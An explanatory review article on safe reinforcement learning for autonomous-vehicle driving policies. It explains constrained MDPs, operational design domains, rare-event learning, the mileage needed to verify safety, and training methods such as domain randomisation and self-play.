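# Safe reinforcement learning for autonomous driving: incomplete training coverage and policy refinement after deployment

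## Driving policies, operating conditions and safety constraints

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself to score higher. Safe reinforcement learning also requires some measure of harm to stay within a limit. Some methods apply this limit only to the finished program, while others apply it throughout training. Researchers have used these methods for the part of an autonomous vehicle that makes driving decisions, such as when to brake, how large a gap to leave and whether to overtake. Developers then don't have to specify the right decision for each situation. But road, weather, traffic and the behaviour of other drivers combine in more ways than any training programme can include, so a vehicle in service will encounter combinations its software never trained on.

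### Where the driving policy sits

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Kiran, Sobh and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard pipeline, which starts with perception. Perception turns camera, radar and laser data into a description of the lane, the drivable area, the positions of cars and pedestrians, and the state of the traffic lights. The driving policy, which some authors call the decision controller or the planner, is a function, usually a neural network, that maps what the vehicle observes to a driving decision. A controller then works out the steering, throttle and braking needed to follow a given path. Perception errors affect the policy's decisions. If the policy receives the wrong distance to the vehicle ahead, for example, it returns a decision suited to that wrong distance.

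In *Beyond Safe Execution* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, the policy receives 259 numbers at each step in simulation. Nineteen cover the vehicle's speed, heading and steering, its distance from the road edges and the next checkpoints on its route. The other 240 are range measurements to surrounding obstacles. The policy returns two numbers between −1 and 1, which the software converts into a target point up to 10 metres ahead and up to 3.7 metres to either side. An output of (0, 0) places the target five metres straight ahead. A safety filter then checks the target and replaces it if it would break a safety condition. Finally, a tracking controller computes steering and speed commands.

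Policies on the two platforms used in much of this research produce different kinds of output. *MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) presents a simulator that builds an unlimited supply of roads from randomly chosen blocks. The policies in its benchmarks output acceleration, braking and steering directly. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) presents nuPlan, which combines 1,282 hours of recorded driving in four cities with a simulator that replays it. Its planners output a trajectory, which is a series of positions and headings for the next few seconds.

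### A car behind a slower truck

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) on a road with two lanes in its direction, 40 metres behind a truck travelling at 20 metres per second. The gap shrinks by five metres each second, so the car will reach the truck in eight seconds unless it slows down or changes lanes.

The state is everything that affects what happens next: the speeds of the car and the truck, the gap between them, and whether another vehicle is approaching in the overtaking lane. An action is one of the car's options, here either slowing down to follow the truck or moving out to overtake it. After each action, the state changes, partly by chance because other drivers are unpredictable, and the car receives a reward, which is a single number. If the designer sets the reward at 0.1 points per metre travelled, the car receives 2.5 points per second at its own speed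 and 2.0 behind the truck.

The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. A point earned ten seconds from now counts for 0.60 of a point at γ = 0.95 per second but only 0.001 at γ = 0.5, so a policy trained with the lower value would gain almost nothing by preparing for a hazard eight seconds away. If γ = 0.95 and the road never ends, following the truck is worth 2.0 / 0.05 = 40 points and overtaking it is worth 2.5 / 0.05 = 50.

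A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state, and the aim of learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return, meaning the highest return on average. This set-up is called a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Many algorithms also learn a value function, which estimates the expected return from a state or an action, and the network that represents it is called the critic. Since a learning algorithm starts without good estimates, it has to try actions with uncertain outcomes as well as repeat those that have worked well. Mistakes made this way harm no one in a simulator, but on a road, learning the effects of late braking by trying it endangers other people.

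### Adding a cost

Now suppose a fast car is in the overtaking lane, so that moving out carries a 5% chance of a collision, and that a collision ends the drive with a reward of −5, the value MetaDrive uses for a crash. The expected return is then 0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 5 = 47.25 for overtaking, compared with 40 for following. The policy with the highest expected return therefore always overtakes, and on average crashes one time in twenty.

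A heavier collision penalty would make following the better choice, but it would have to exceed 150 points at a 5% collision risk and 950 points at a 1% risk. Because the reward weighs collisions against time saved, the penalty needed also depends on how much time the risky manoeuvre saves.

The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the two quantities apart. Beside the reward r it has a cost c, here 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and the designer sets a limit d on the expected total:

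maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

where E stands for the average over everything that may happen under the policy. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form, with several costs and a limit for each. Other authors reverse the sign: Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, require a constraint value of at least zero, which comes to the same thing. One common family of algorithms solves the problem by raising or lowering the price of cost during training until the limit holds.

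With d = 0.001, a policy that always overtakes has an expected cost of 0.05, fifty times the limit, while one that always follows has zero expected cost. The best policy under the constraint overtakes on 2% of approaches and follows on the rest, which brings the expected cost to exactly 0.001 and earns slightly more reward than always following. A limit on expected cost therefore restricts how often the policy performs the dangerous manoeuvre but does not forbid it. For this reason, the literature distinguishes cumulative constraints like this one from instantaneous constraints, which apply at every step. A safety filter enforces instantaneous constraints.

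The cost limit can also be loose enough to allow collisions. In MetaDrive's safe-driving task, each time step in collision adds 1 to the cost, and the benchmark's constrained algorithms train against a limit of 1. A policy can meet that limit and still average one collision per drive, if each collision lasts a single time step.

Neither kind of constraint determines whether a car that is safe now will stay safe. Suppose the car is three metres behind the truck and still closing at 5 m/s. It has not hit anything, but if its policy never brakes harder than 3 m/s², it needs about 4.2 metres to match the truck's speed, so a collision is already certain. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, use the term feasible set for the states from which a vehicle stays safe indefinitely if it follows a given policy. This set depends on the policy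 as well as the road. If the policy braked at 6 m/s², the car would need only about 2.1 metres, and the same state would be in the set.

### Operating conditions, design domains and scenarios

The truck example leaves out most of what varies on a road. An operating condition is one full combination of road, weather, light, traffic, vehicle state and the behaviour of other road users. One example is a wet motorway at dusk in dense traffic, where the vehicle has half-worn tyres and a truck driver drifts over the lane marking. If the rain turns to sleet, the operating condition changes and the braking distances above no longer hold.

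The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions for which a driving system is declared fit. The manufacturer writes it as a list of limits, such as motorways with separated carriageways, speeds up to 110 km/h, daylight or dusk, and no snow or ice. Sleet falls outside that ODD, so the system should not be driving in it at all. Some systems recognise such a change in conditions and switch a function off. The ODD defines where the manufacturer must be able to show that the system drives safely, but it is not evidence that the system does so.

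A scenario is a concrete stretch of driving, with a road layout, a starting state and other road users. For example, the car starts 40 metres behind a truck at 25 metres per second, a third vehicle is 60 metres back in the other lane at 33 metres per second, and the scenario runs for 20 seconds. Training and testing use scenarios because a computer can run a specific scenario but not a range of weather and speeds. An ODD contains many operating conditions, and each allows any number of scenarios, depending on where the road users start and what they do. Any collection of scenarios, however large, is therefore a sample from the ODD, and a policy's success on that sample is evidence about the rest of the ODD only to the extent that the rest resembles it.

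### Imitation, reinforcement, offline and online

Imitation learning produces a driving policy without trial and error. A network is trained on recordings of human drivers to output what the driver did in each recorded situation, so it needs no reward and no risky experiments. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) explains that training reduces error on the states the expert visited, but in service the network's own small errors carry the vehicle into states the expert never demonstrated, where the errors can compound. For example, if all the recorded drivers ease off 40 metres behind the truck, a network that eases off a little late can end up 15 metres behind it and closing fast, with no recording of what a driver does there.

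Reinforcement learning trains a policy on the consequences of its own actions, including mistakes, so it requires an environment where the policy can make them. It combines well with imitation learning. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) describes a policy trained on more than 100,000 miles of urban driving with both imitation and simple rewards. In the most challenging test scenarios, this policy failed over 38% less often than policies trained by imitation alone. Imitation alone was adequate in the easy scenarios, which the demonstrations covered well.

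Online and offline reinforcement learning differ in where the experience comes from. In online learning, the current policy acts and is updated using the results, whether on real roads or in a simulator. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines offline reinforcement learning as using previously collected data without gathering more. People easily confuse it with imitation learning and off-policy learning. Imitation learning uses the same recordings but copies the actions in them, while offline reinforcement learning uses the recorded rewards to estimate which actions led to better returns. Off-policy learning can use data from any policy but, as *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out, often continues to collect data as well.

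Offline learning avoids dangerous experiments, but the algorithm can learn only from recorded data. If no recorded driver ever braked hard behind a truck on a wet road, the algorithm has to extrapolate the value of doing so because it cannot try it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore says that the safety of offline learning depends on what the dataset covers.

### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

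A driving policy can be tested in open loop or closed loop. In an open-loop test, the policy receives each recorded situation in turn, and the tester measures how much its output differs from what the human driver did. The output does not affect the next situation, which always comes from the recording. In a closed-loop test, the output moves the simulated car, so the next observation depends on where the car has gone.

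If the recorded human driver overtook a truck, a policy that would have slowed down and followed it safely scores badly in open-loop evaluation, because its action differs from the driver's. A policy that drifts ten centimetres towards the barrier every second scores well, because each step restarts from the recorded position and the drift never accumulates. In closed-loop evaluation, where the policy's own actions move the car, the first policy passes and the second hits the barrier.

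A policy can be better at predicting human drivers and still be worse at driving. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) used nuPlan to test a small network that received only the car's own recent motion and the centreline of its route. It scored 86 out of 100 for predicting the human driver's path (open loop) and 50 for driving in simulation (closed loop). An old hand-written car-following rule scored 38 and 76.

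Closed-loop simulation can produce collisions that are artefacts of the simulation. In its simpler version, the other vehicles replay their recorded paths without reacting to the test car, so one can hit the test car from behind if it brakes where the human driver did not. nuPlan also offers a version in which the other vehicles react by following a car-following rule, but pedestrians and cyclists still replay the recording.

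### Training first, refining later

One proposed way to deal with incomplete training is to first train the policy on a broad range of scenarios, mostly in simulation, where a crash hurts nobody. Developers then deploy the policy and keep improving it using the situations it encounters, under constraints meant to prevent the improvement process from causing harm. In Ni and Kamgarpour's formal version, the algorithm may violate the constraint any number of times during training. In the real world, it faces a new and unknown task, and every policy it tries, including the intermediate ones, must satisfy the constraint.

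Refinement, meaning any change to a policy after deployment, can take place on the vehicle. In *Beyond Safe Execution*, Li and colleagues pre-trained the policy of a small uncrewed ground vehicle on 24 drives by a human, then let it keep learning as it steered around obstacles, while a safety filter checked every action. Because this form of learning tries out actions on a real vehicle, the safety protection has to work from the first update onwards.

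In the other form, the policy does not change while the vehicle drives. The fleet sends back recordings, the developer trains a new version on them offline, and the new version replaces the old one if it passes its tests. *ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao et al., 2026) studies this kind of update, using regrouped nuPlan recordings instead of fleet data. No vehicle has to take a risk to learn. The danger comes at release, when a fault in the new version reaches every vehicle that installs it. The new version is therefore compared with the deployed policy, the version already in service.

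## Why training cannot cover every operating condition

Refining a policy after deployment is worth the risk only if training beforehand cannot cover every operating condition. Researchers often call full coverage infeasible, but they use the word for three different claims: that nobody can list all the conditions a vehicle will meet, that some conditions are too rare for a learning algorithm to see enough examples of them, and that nobody can verify that the finished policy succeeds in every condition. These claims rest on separate arguments, so refuting one does not necessarily refute the others.

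### Listing the conditions

Suppose, for illustration, that ten factors describe an operating condition, including road type, road surface, rain, light, traffic density and the behaviour of the nearest driver, and that each factor has five possible values. That makes 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. If the policy practises each combination in 1,000 episodes (runs through a scenario) of 20 seconds each, training takes about 6,200 years of driving.

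A developer running 10,000 simulations in parallel, each at the speed of real traffic, would finish in under eight months, but with fifteen factors instead of ten, the same computers would need about 1,900 years. Five values per factor is also a coarse sample, since speed, distance and grip vary continuously. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) gives the general rule that learning a smooth function of d variables to within an error ε takes on the order of (1/ε)ᵈ evaluations on a grid. The mathematician Richard Bellman named this rapid growth with d the curse of dimensionality.

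More computing power doesn't help with factors that nobody thought of. If the developer's ten factors leave out truck spray on wet roads, none of the 9,765,625 combinations will include it. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Dynamically Conservative Self-Driving Planner for Long-Tail Cases* that cases such as road closures, accidents and road users who break traffic rules cannot all be listed, even after millions of test miles.

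### Rare events and the learning signal

A condition can be on the list and still hardly ever occur. Suppose a truck ahead sheds its load in one episode out of a million. An algorithm that trains on natural episodes, in which events occur as often as they do on the road, needs 100 million episodes on average to collect 100 examples. If each episode lasts 20 seconds, that is 63 years of driving, and the episodes with a shed load make up 33 minutes of it.

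The few examples also have little influence on training. A neural network learns through many small changes to its parameters. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm averages over the batch to estimate the gradient, the direction in which to move each parameter to raise the expected return. With 10,000 episodes per batch, 99% of batches contain no shed load. The policy learns nothing about shed loads from those batches, but random variation in ordinary driving still changes its parameters.

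Suppose one episode in a million includes a shed load and pushes a parameter one unit in the right direction, while each uneventful episode pushes it one unit up or down at random. The true average push is then one millionth of a unit. The random pushes mostly cancel, but their average over n episodes is still off by about 1/√n, so it takes about a trillion episodes for the error to shrink to the size of the signal. If the algorithm could ignore the uneventful episodes, a million would be enough, because that is how many it takes on average to encounter one shed load.

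Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, prove a general version of this result. They compare a gradient estimate that uses all the data with one that uses only the safety-critical data. If safety-critical events make up one part in 10ʳ of the data, the variance of the first estimate is at least 10ʳ times that of the second, or at least a million times for a one-in-a-million event. The proof assumes that uneventful data contribute nothing to the gradient on average, and that individual gradients are about as large in uneventful driving as in dangerous driving. They say the second assumption fits best at the start of learning, when the network's parameters are still random, so the bound describes an untrained network better than a nearly trained one.

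The problem gets worse as the policy improves, because a safer policy produces fewer dangerous situations to learn from. Standard remedies for unbalanced data are not enough. According to Liu and Feng, these remedies work in perception tasks when the imbalance is below about a thousand to one, but the imbalance in safety-critical driving data often exceeds a million to one.

Collecting only crashes would not solve this. According to the 2022 version of the paper, the algorithm also needs near misses in which the car escaped, because crashes provide the penalty for failing but not the reward for escaping. Even a crash recording may be mostly ordinary driving until another road user does something dangerous. Recorded datasets are a poor source in any case because they often contain only typical behaviour, as Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019) note in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event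 situations for autonomous vehicles*.

### How many miles would show that a car is safe

Proving that a policy drives correctly in every condition requires a definition of "correctly". *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck approaching from behind. Whether that was correct depends on how much the car endangered people nearby and whether the specification forbids running a red light under any circumstances. The paper therefore estimates the probability that a safety measure, such as the time to collision, falls below a chosen threshold in normal traffic, instead of trying to prove correctness.

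Estimating a small crash probability takes a great deal of driving. If a car has a probability p of a fatal crash in each mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. If the car does drive n miles without a fatal crash, a tester can rule out with 95% confidence every value of p that would have made this record less than 5% likely. Solving e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives pn ≈ 3, so p is at most about 3/n, a bound known as the rule of three. After a million miles without a fatal crash, for example, the tester can conclude only that the rate is at most about three per million miles.

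In 2013, there were 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock (2016) for the research organisation RAND, calculates that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred along the way, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

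Kalra and Paddock also asked how far the cars would have to drive to measure their failure rate to within 20%, and to show that it is 20% lower than the human rate:

| What the test has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, given no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
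| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row allows a 20% chance that the test misses a real improvement. Smaller improvements take much more driving to confirm, and showing that the cars cause 5% fewer deaths would take 215 billion miles.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, calculate that showing a car is as safe as human drivers takes at least 30 million miles of testing, about a ninth of the RAND figure. They assume that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours at 30 miles per hour, which is about three times the RAND rate per mile. They also set the minimum distance at 1/p, where p is the probability of a fatal accident per mile, whereas the rule of three requires 3/p. These two choices explain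 the whole gap. They acknowledge the weakness of 1/p and prove that a car whose fatal accident probability is p has at least a 13.5% chance of completing that distance without a fatal accident, though the actual chance is about 37%.

Their better-known figure of 30 billion miles uses a stricter target, because they consider it reasonable to assume that society will accept driverless cars only if the cars are a thousand times safer than human drivers. That assumption accounts for the entire thousandfold increase in distance, and someone who would accept a car as safe as a human driver has no reason to adopt it.

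Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost the RAND minimum. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, the company added 50 million of those miles in the last three months, but has still not driven far enough to analyse fatal crashes separately. At 50 million miles a quarter, it would reach 8.8 billion miles in about 43 years.

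Waymo's cars have driven more than enough miles to assess their rate of injury crashes. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same five areas. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, separately studied about 50 million of Waymo's miles and found an 81% lower rate of injury crashes, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. The claim that driving can't verify safety therefore holds for deaths and other equally rare failures, but not for injuries.

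Waymo could collect the miles behind these results only by carrying passengers on public roads, so the evidence came after deployment. The averages also hide variation; in Austin, the IIHS found a crash rate 4% above that of human drivers, though on a small sample. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that aggregate safety figures can obscure edge cases. A policy could reduce injury crashes by 82% and still fail every time it meets a particular rare condition.

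Another objection is that the mileage estimates ignore all evidence except miles driven. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that nobody would put a car on the road without good reasons to think it safe, and that testers should ask how much the driving adds to those reasons. Suppose the engineers are 90% sure that their car has a tenth of the death rate of human drivers, and that if they are wrong it has ten times the human rate. After 27.5 million miles without a death, a tenth of the RAND distance, they can be 99.4% sure. If they started at 50%, they reach only 95%. This lower mileage also depends on assuming in advance that the car's true rate does not fall between those two values. The post concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the conclusion depends heavily on the engineers' prior confidence.

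### Traffic that changes and reacts

All of these calculations depend on past miles being a fair sample of future ones. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that a company could violate this assumption simply by driving on empty roads. Traffic also changes over time. Cities redesign junctions, and delivery riders switch from bicycles to faster electric ones, so a policy that judged gaps well in last year's traffic may judge them badly now. The human benchmark changes too. Kalra and Paddock note that the American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

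Other drivers also respond to the policy, and recordings made before deployment can't contain their reactions to it. If a car always leaves a 40-metre gap behind a truck, drivers in the next lane can learn to cut into the gap, and the policy then faces situations that used to be rare.

A simulator may also omit some operating conditions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a simulator that predicts the accident rate of one policy almost perfectly. The developer then replaces that policy with one that, once in a hundred million times, does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. The simulator could have passed the earlier check without modelling this reaction, because the old policy never provoked it. The same problem arises with every change to the planning software.

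### Estimating how much is still unseen

A developer who can't list every type of scenario can still estimate how much is missing. The simplest model is the coupon collector's problem, in which someone buys packets that each contain a random coupon until they have the full set. If there are N equally likely types, collecting all of them takes about N(ln N + 0.58) draws on average, because the last few types take a long time to turn up. For the 9,765,625 combinations above, that is about 163 million scenarios, or 103 years of driving at 20 seconds per scenario. After 9,765,625 draws, about 3.6 million combinations would still be missing.

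Real scenarios are not equally likely, so seeing every type takes more draws than it would if they were. A type that occurs once in a billion scenarios takes a billion draws on average to appear. The formula also depends on N, which nobody knows for real traffic.

The Good–Turing estimator, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, doesn't need N. It estimates the probability that the next scenario will be of an unseen type as f₁/n, where n is the number of scenarios recorded and f₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once among them. The reasoning is that when one scenario is removed from the log, its type is missing from the rest only if that type appeared once, which is true of a fraction f₁/n of the scenarios.

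If a fleet records 100,000 scenarios and 200 types appear exactly once, about 0.2% of future scenarios will be of a new type. Suppose the policy fails in one new type out of a hundred. It then fails in two scenarios out of 100,000, or about once in 280 hours of driving, even if it handles every familiar type perfectly.

An estimate of how often new types of scenario will appear depends on how the developer defines the types. If the types ignore the road surface, a first encounter with sleet counts as one more rain scenario. The estimate also assumes that future scenarios come from the same traffic as the recorded ones, so a developer cannot use a log from Phoenix to predict how much will be new in a snowy city. Some types may still be missing when the estimate is zero. Even if every type in the log appears several times, the rule of three only bounds the probability of any particular unseen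 type at about 3/n, where n is the number of recorded scenarios.

### Learning rules that carry over

One counterargument is that a policy doesn't have to be trained on every combination of conditions. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed and shrinks as grip increases, so a policy that has learned both relations can brake correctly at a combination of speed and surface that was absent from its training.

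The ten-factor example contains 1,125 pairs of values, such as "wet road and low sun", and 15,000 triples. A thousand randomly chosen scenarios would almost certainly include every pair and miss only about five triples, although they cover just 0.01% of the combinations of all ten factors. If every hazard came from two or three factors acting together, a modest training set would contain nearly all of them. Liu and Feng also see some hope in generalisation, since people learn to drive in under 100 hours. They suggest that models trained on large amounts of text and images might supply the background knowledge that driving data lack, but warn that such models also produce false information.

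For training, this reply rebuts much of the claim about enumeration, because a policy does not have to learn each combination of factors separately. It does not address factors missing from the list. Rare events also remain a problem when they require a response that common events don't teach. A policy may learn a great deal about gaps between vehicles from ordinary traffic and still learn nothing about how to respond to a ladder sliding across the lane.

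The problem of verification remains in full, because developers still have to check whether the policy generalises. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the arguments for generalising from a list of passed scenarios weak at best, even when the developer has taken care not to tune the policy to the test.

### Oversampling rare events

Researchers can choose how often an event occurs in a simulator, whatever its frequency on real roads. In *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021) trained a policy to follow another car on a motorway. The car ahead normally kept its acceleration and braking within 2 m/s², but about once an hour it braked at 3 to 6 m/s². Over 5,000 episodes of up to five minutes each, the policy could meet about 400 of these emergency stops, and the researchers could have set a higher rate.

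The same method works for the shed load. If the simulator includes one in every tenth episode, collecting 100 examples takes 1,000 episodes instead of 100 million. The policy might then learn to treat shed loads as common and drive too cautiously behind trucks. To prevent this, the algorithm can use importance sampling, which multiplies each example's contribution by the ratio of its natural frequency to its artificial one, here 0.000001/0.1 = 0.00001.

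Importance sampling works well when only one variable is sampled at an unnatural frequency. When many are, the algorithm has to multiply their ratios of natural to sampled frequency, and a few samples can get enormous weights. If each variable raises the average squared weight by a factor of 1.5, ten variables raise it about 58-fold and fifty raise it about 640 million-fold. According to Liu and Feng, this is why most testing methods of this kind only handle short stretches of road with a few other vehicles. Their alternative, dense deep reinforcement learning, keeps the safety-critical data and drops the rest. They have used it to train simulated drivers that provoke dangerous situations for a car under test, and report that it greatly reduces the variance of the gradient.

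Oversampling rare events in training requires knowing which events to oversample. Sarkar and Czarnecki address this with a model of how people behave in traffic when their reasoning is limited, fitted to a large set of recorded driving. They use it to estimate the probability of rare behaviours and to generate new situations that contain them. Tesla has proposed collecting cases where its software would have acted differently from the human driver, though Liu and Feng found no published details.

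Oversampling solves the problem of rarity for events that a developer has recognised and can simulate well. Unrecognised events must first be identified, because a developer can't oversample something that isn't in the simulator. Oversampling also reduces the number of test runs needed to estimate a small failure probability, because dangerous events occur more often in the test. But the estimate is accurate only if the simulator is, and nobody has a practical way to check a simulator to the accuracy needed for failures that occur once in a billion hours.

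### Narrowing the design domain

A manufacturer can also declare the system fit for fewer conditions. If the operational design domain (ODD) allows only three of the five values for each of the ten factors, the number of combinations falls from 9,765,625 to 59,049, and the training time falls from 6,200 years to 37. This is the most direct reply to the claim that the conditions cannot all be enumerated in training. It also removes some rare events altogether, as when excluding ice removes every hazard that involves ice.

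An operational design domain (ODD) for city streets can exclude snow, but it can't exclude the behaviour of other people, such as drivers who run red lights. Zhou and colleagues add that developers can only exclude conditions they already know to be dangerous, so the car can still fail in an unexpected case inside its ODD.

One proposed method has the car recognise unfamiliar situations while driving. It uses several models of how surrounding traffic will move, each trained on a different random sample of the data. The models' predictions differ more in situations where data are scarce. The car evaluates candidate policies, from bold to cautious, under every model and picks the one whose worst predicted outcome is best. In the CARLA driving simulator, this avoided potential collisions in rare cases without lowering average speed in ordinary ones. The method assumes that a sufficiently cautious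 policy can always get through safely, and it excludes cases in which no action could prevent a collision.

Narrowing the ODD also doesn't reduce the number of miles needed to verify a given failure rate, because the rule of three doesn't depend on how many conditions the ODD includes. Showing that a car matches a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles takes 275 million miles without a death, whether the ODD covers one city or a continent. If people drive more safely in the chosen conditions than elsewhere, the car has to match a lower death rate, which takes more miles to show. If the rate is half as high, the test takes 550 million miles.

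The evidence also covers only the ODD in which the car collected it. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* reports that it practically never snows in the areas Waymo's figures cover, and that the comparison with human drivers excludes motorways. If Waymo expands to a city with hard winters, its 271.3 million miles will provide almost no evidence about how its cars drive on snow.

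## Training on a broad range of scenarios

Developers can't put every operating condition into training, but they do choose which scenarios a policy trains on and how often each kind appears. This choice is the training distribution, written q below. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lamarck's Driving School*, make it an explicit part of the training objective:

J(θ, q) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], with scenarios drawn from q

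Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, which are trained to maximize the expected return J for a given q. A different q can therefore lead to a different policy.

Suppose the car cannot detect a wet road. A bold policy earns an average return of 50 on dry roads and 10 on wet ones, and a cautious policy earns 45 and 40. If 1% of the training scenarios are wet, the bold policy has the higher expected return, 49.6 against 44.95. If half of them are wet, the cautious policy has the higher expected return, 42.5 against 30. The expected returns are equal when one scenario in seven is wet. A scenario that never occurs under q adds nothing to J, so training does not reward the policy for handling it.

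### Replaying recorded traffic

The most direct way to build a training distribution is to replay recordings of real traffic. The simulator rebuilds the road from the recorded map and puts the other vehicles where they were recorded. According to Li and colleagues, MetaDrive can import about 20,000 scenarios from Waymo's recordings. Like nuPlan, MetaDrive can make the other vehicles either follow their recorded paths or react by a car-following rule. MetaDrive uses the intelligent driver model (IDM), which sets a vehicle's acceleration from its speed and its gap to the vehicle ahead.

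Replayed recordings contain real junctions and mixtures of traffic that are hard to invent, but few emergencies. Replayed vehicles also never react to the policy. Vehicles controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) do react, but they all follow the same rule, and none drives the way a distracted or drunk person would.

### Generating new roads

Procedural generation uses rules to build new roads. MetaDrive uses seven types of road block: straight road, curve, ramp, fork, roundabout, T-junction and four-way junction. The program picks a type at random, draws values for features such as lane width and curvature, and rotates the block to fit an open end of the existing road. If the new block overlaps the road, the program tries another. After a fixed number of failures, it removes the previous block and continues from there.

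Li and colleagues used this generator to measure how performance on new roads depends on the number of training scenarios. They trained policies on different numbers of generated maps, using two standard learning algorithms and five runs of each experiment, and tested them on maps outside the training set. Policies trained on a single map did far worse on the test maps than on the one they were trained on. As the number of training maps grew, the success rate on the test maps kept rising, and crashes and road departures fell sharply. With enough training maps, the policies drove as well on the test maps as on the training maps.

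Because the same generator made both sets of maps, this curve shows how many samples a policy needs to learn that generator's roads. Li and colleagues found a similar improvement when they trained policies on increasing numbers of recorded Waymo scenarios and tested them on others. Above 100 training scenarios, the policies did slightly better on the test set than on the training set. The researchers suspect this is because people had picked the test scenarios by hand, whereas the raw training scenarios included some invalid ones.

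Li and colleagues found that the improvement from training on more generated maps did not carry over to recorded Waymo scenarios. In another experiment, they kept the training set at 100 scenarios and gradually replaced generated scenarios with recorded ones, from none to all. The success rate on recorded test scenarios rose with the recorded share. All the scenarios ran in MetaDrive with the same simulated physics, so the policies failed to transfer between two sets of roads and traffic, although Li and colleagues describe this as a gap between simulation and reality. A real road would add differences in tyres, brakes and sensors.

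### Randomising physics and sensors

Domain randomisation draws new values for the simulator's uncertain settings in each episode. MetaDrive can vary a vehicle's wheel friction, suspension stiffness and size, and its sensors' noise and field of view. Ye and colleagues also list engine force, braking force, maximum steering angle and mass among the settings in a training distribution.

A car at 25 metres per second needs about 40 metres to stop if the friction coefficient is 0.8, as on a dry road, and about 106 metres if it is 0.3. A policy trained only at 0.8 can learn to start braking 40 metres before an obstacle, which is 66 metres too late on the slippery road. A policy trained across this whole range of friction can learn to leave more room. If it also observes how the car responds to the brakes, it can adjust to the grip; otherwise it has to drive everywhere as if the road might be slippery.

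Randomisation covers only effects that have a setting in the simulator. If the simulator samples friction once per drive, the policy never trains on a patch of ice halfway round a bend. If it samples sensor noise independently at each time step, the policy never trains with a muddy lens that hides the same part of the view for an hour. The designer also has to guess the range for each setting.

### Self-play

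In self-play, one policy drives many or all of the vehicles in a simulation. As *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains, each vehicle passes its own observations to a shared network, which returns that vehicle's action. The learning algorithm then updates the network using the experience of all the vehicles. The traffic reacts to the learner and improves along with it, so the interactions get harder without anyone designing them. *TerraZero* (2026) calls this an automatic curriculum.

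*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest published example, a policy trained on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving without any recordings of human drivers. The simulator, Gigaflow, produces 42 years of driving per hour on one computer with eight graphics processors. At that rate, the ten days of training reported in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) amount to about 10,000 years of driving, at an average speed of 18 km/h.

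Gigaflow uses reward conditioning to keep copies of one policy from all driving alike. The weights in the reward function vary during training, and the policy receives them as an input. A vehicle penalized lightly for braking hard, for instance, will drive differently from one penalized heavily. The policy therefore trains among vehicles with many driving styles.

The finished policy achieved the best results so far on three independent benchmarks. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that it beat earlier methods in recorded scenarios with human traffic, which were not part of its training. In simulation it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports this as more than three million kilometres between collisions or road departures. American drivers have a reported crash about every 850,000 kilometres, according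 to the figures Kalra and Paddock used. But the simulated test was also self-play, so the three-million-kilometre figure measures how well the policy drives among copies of itself.

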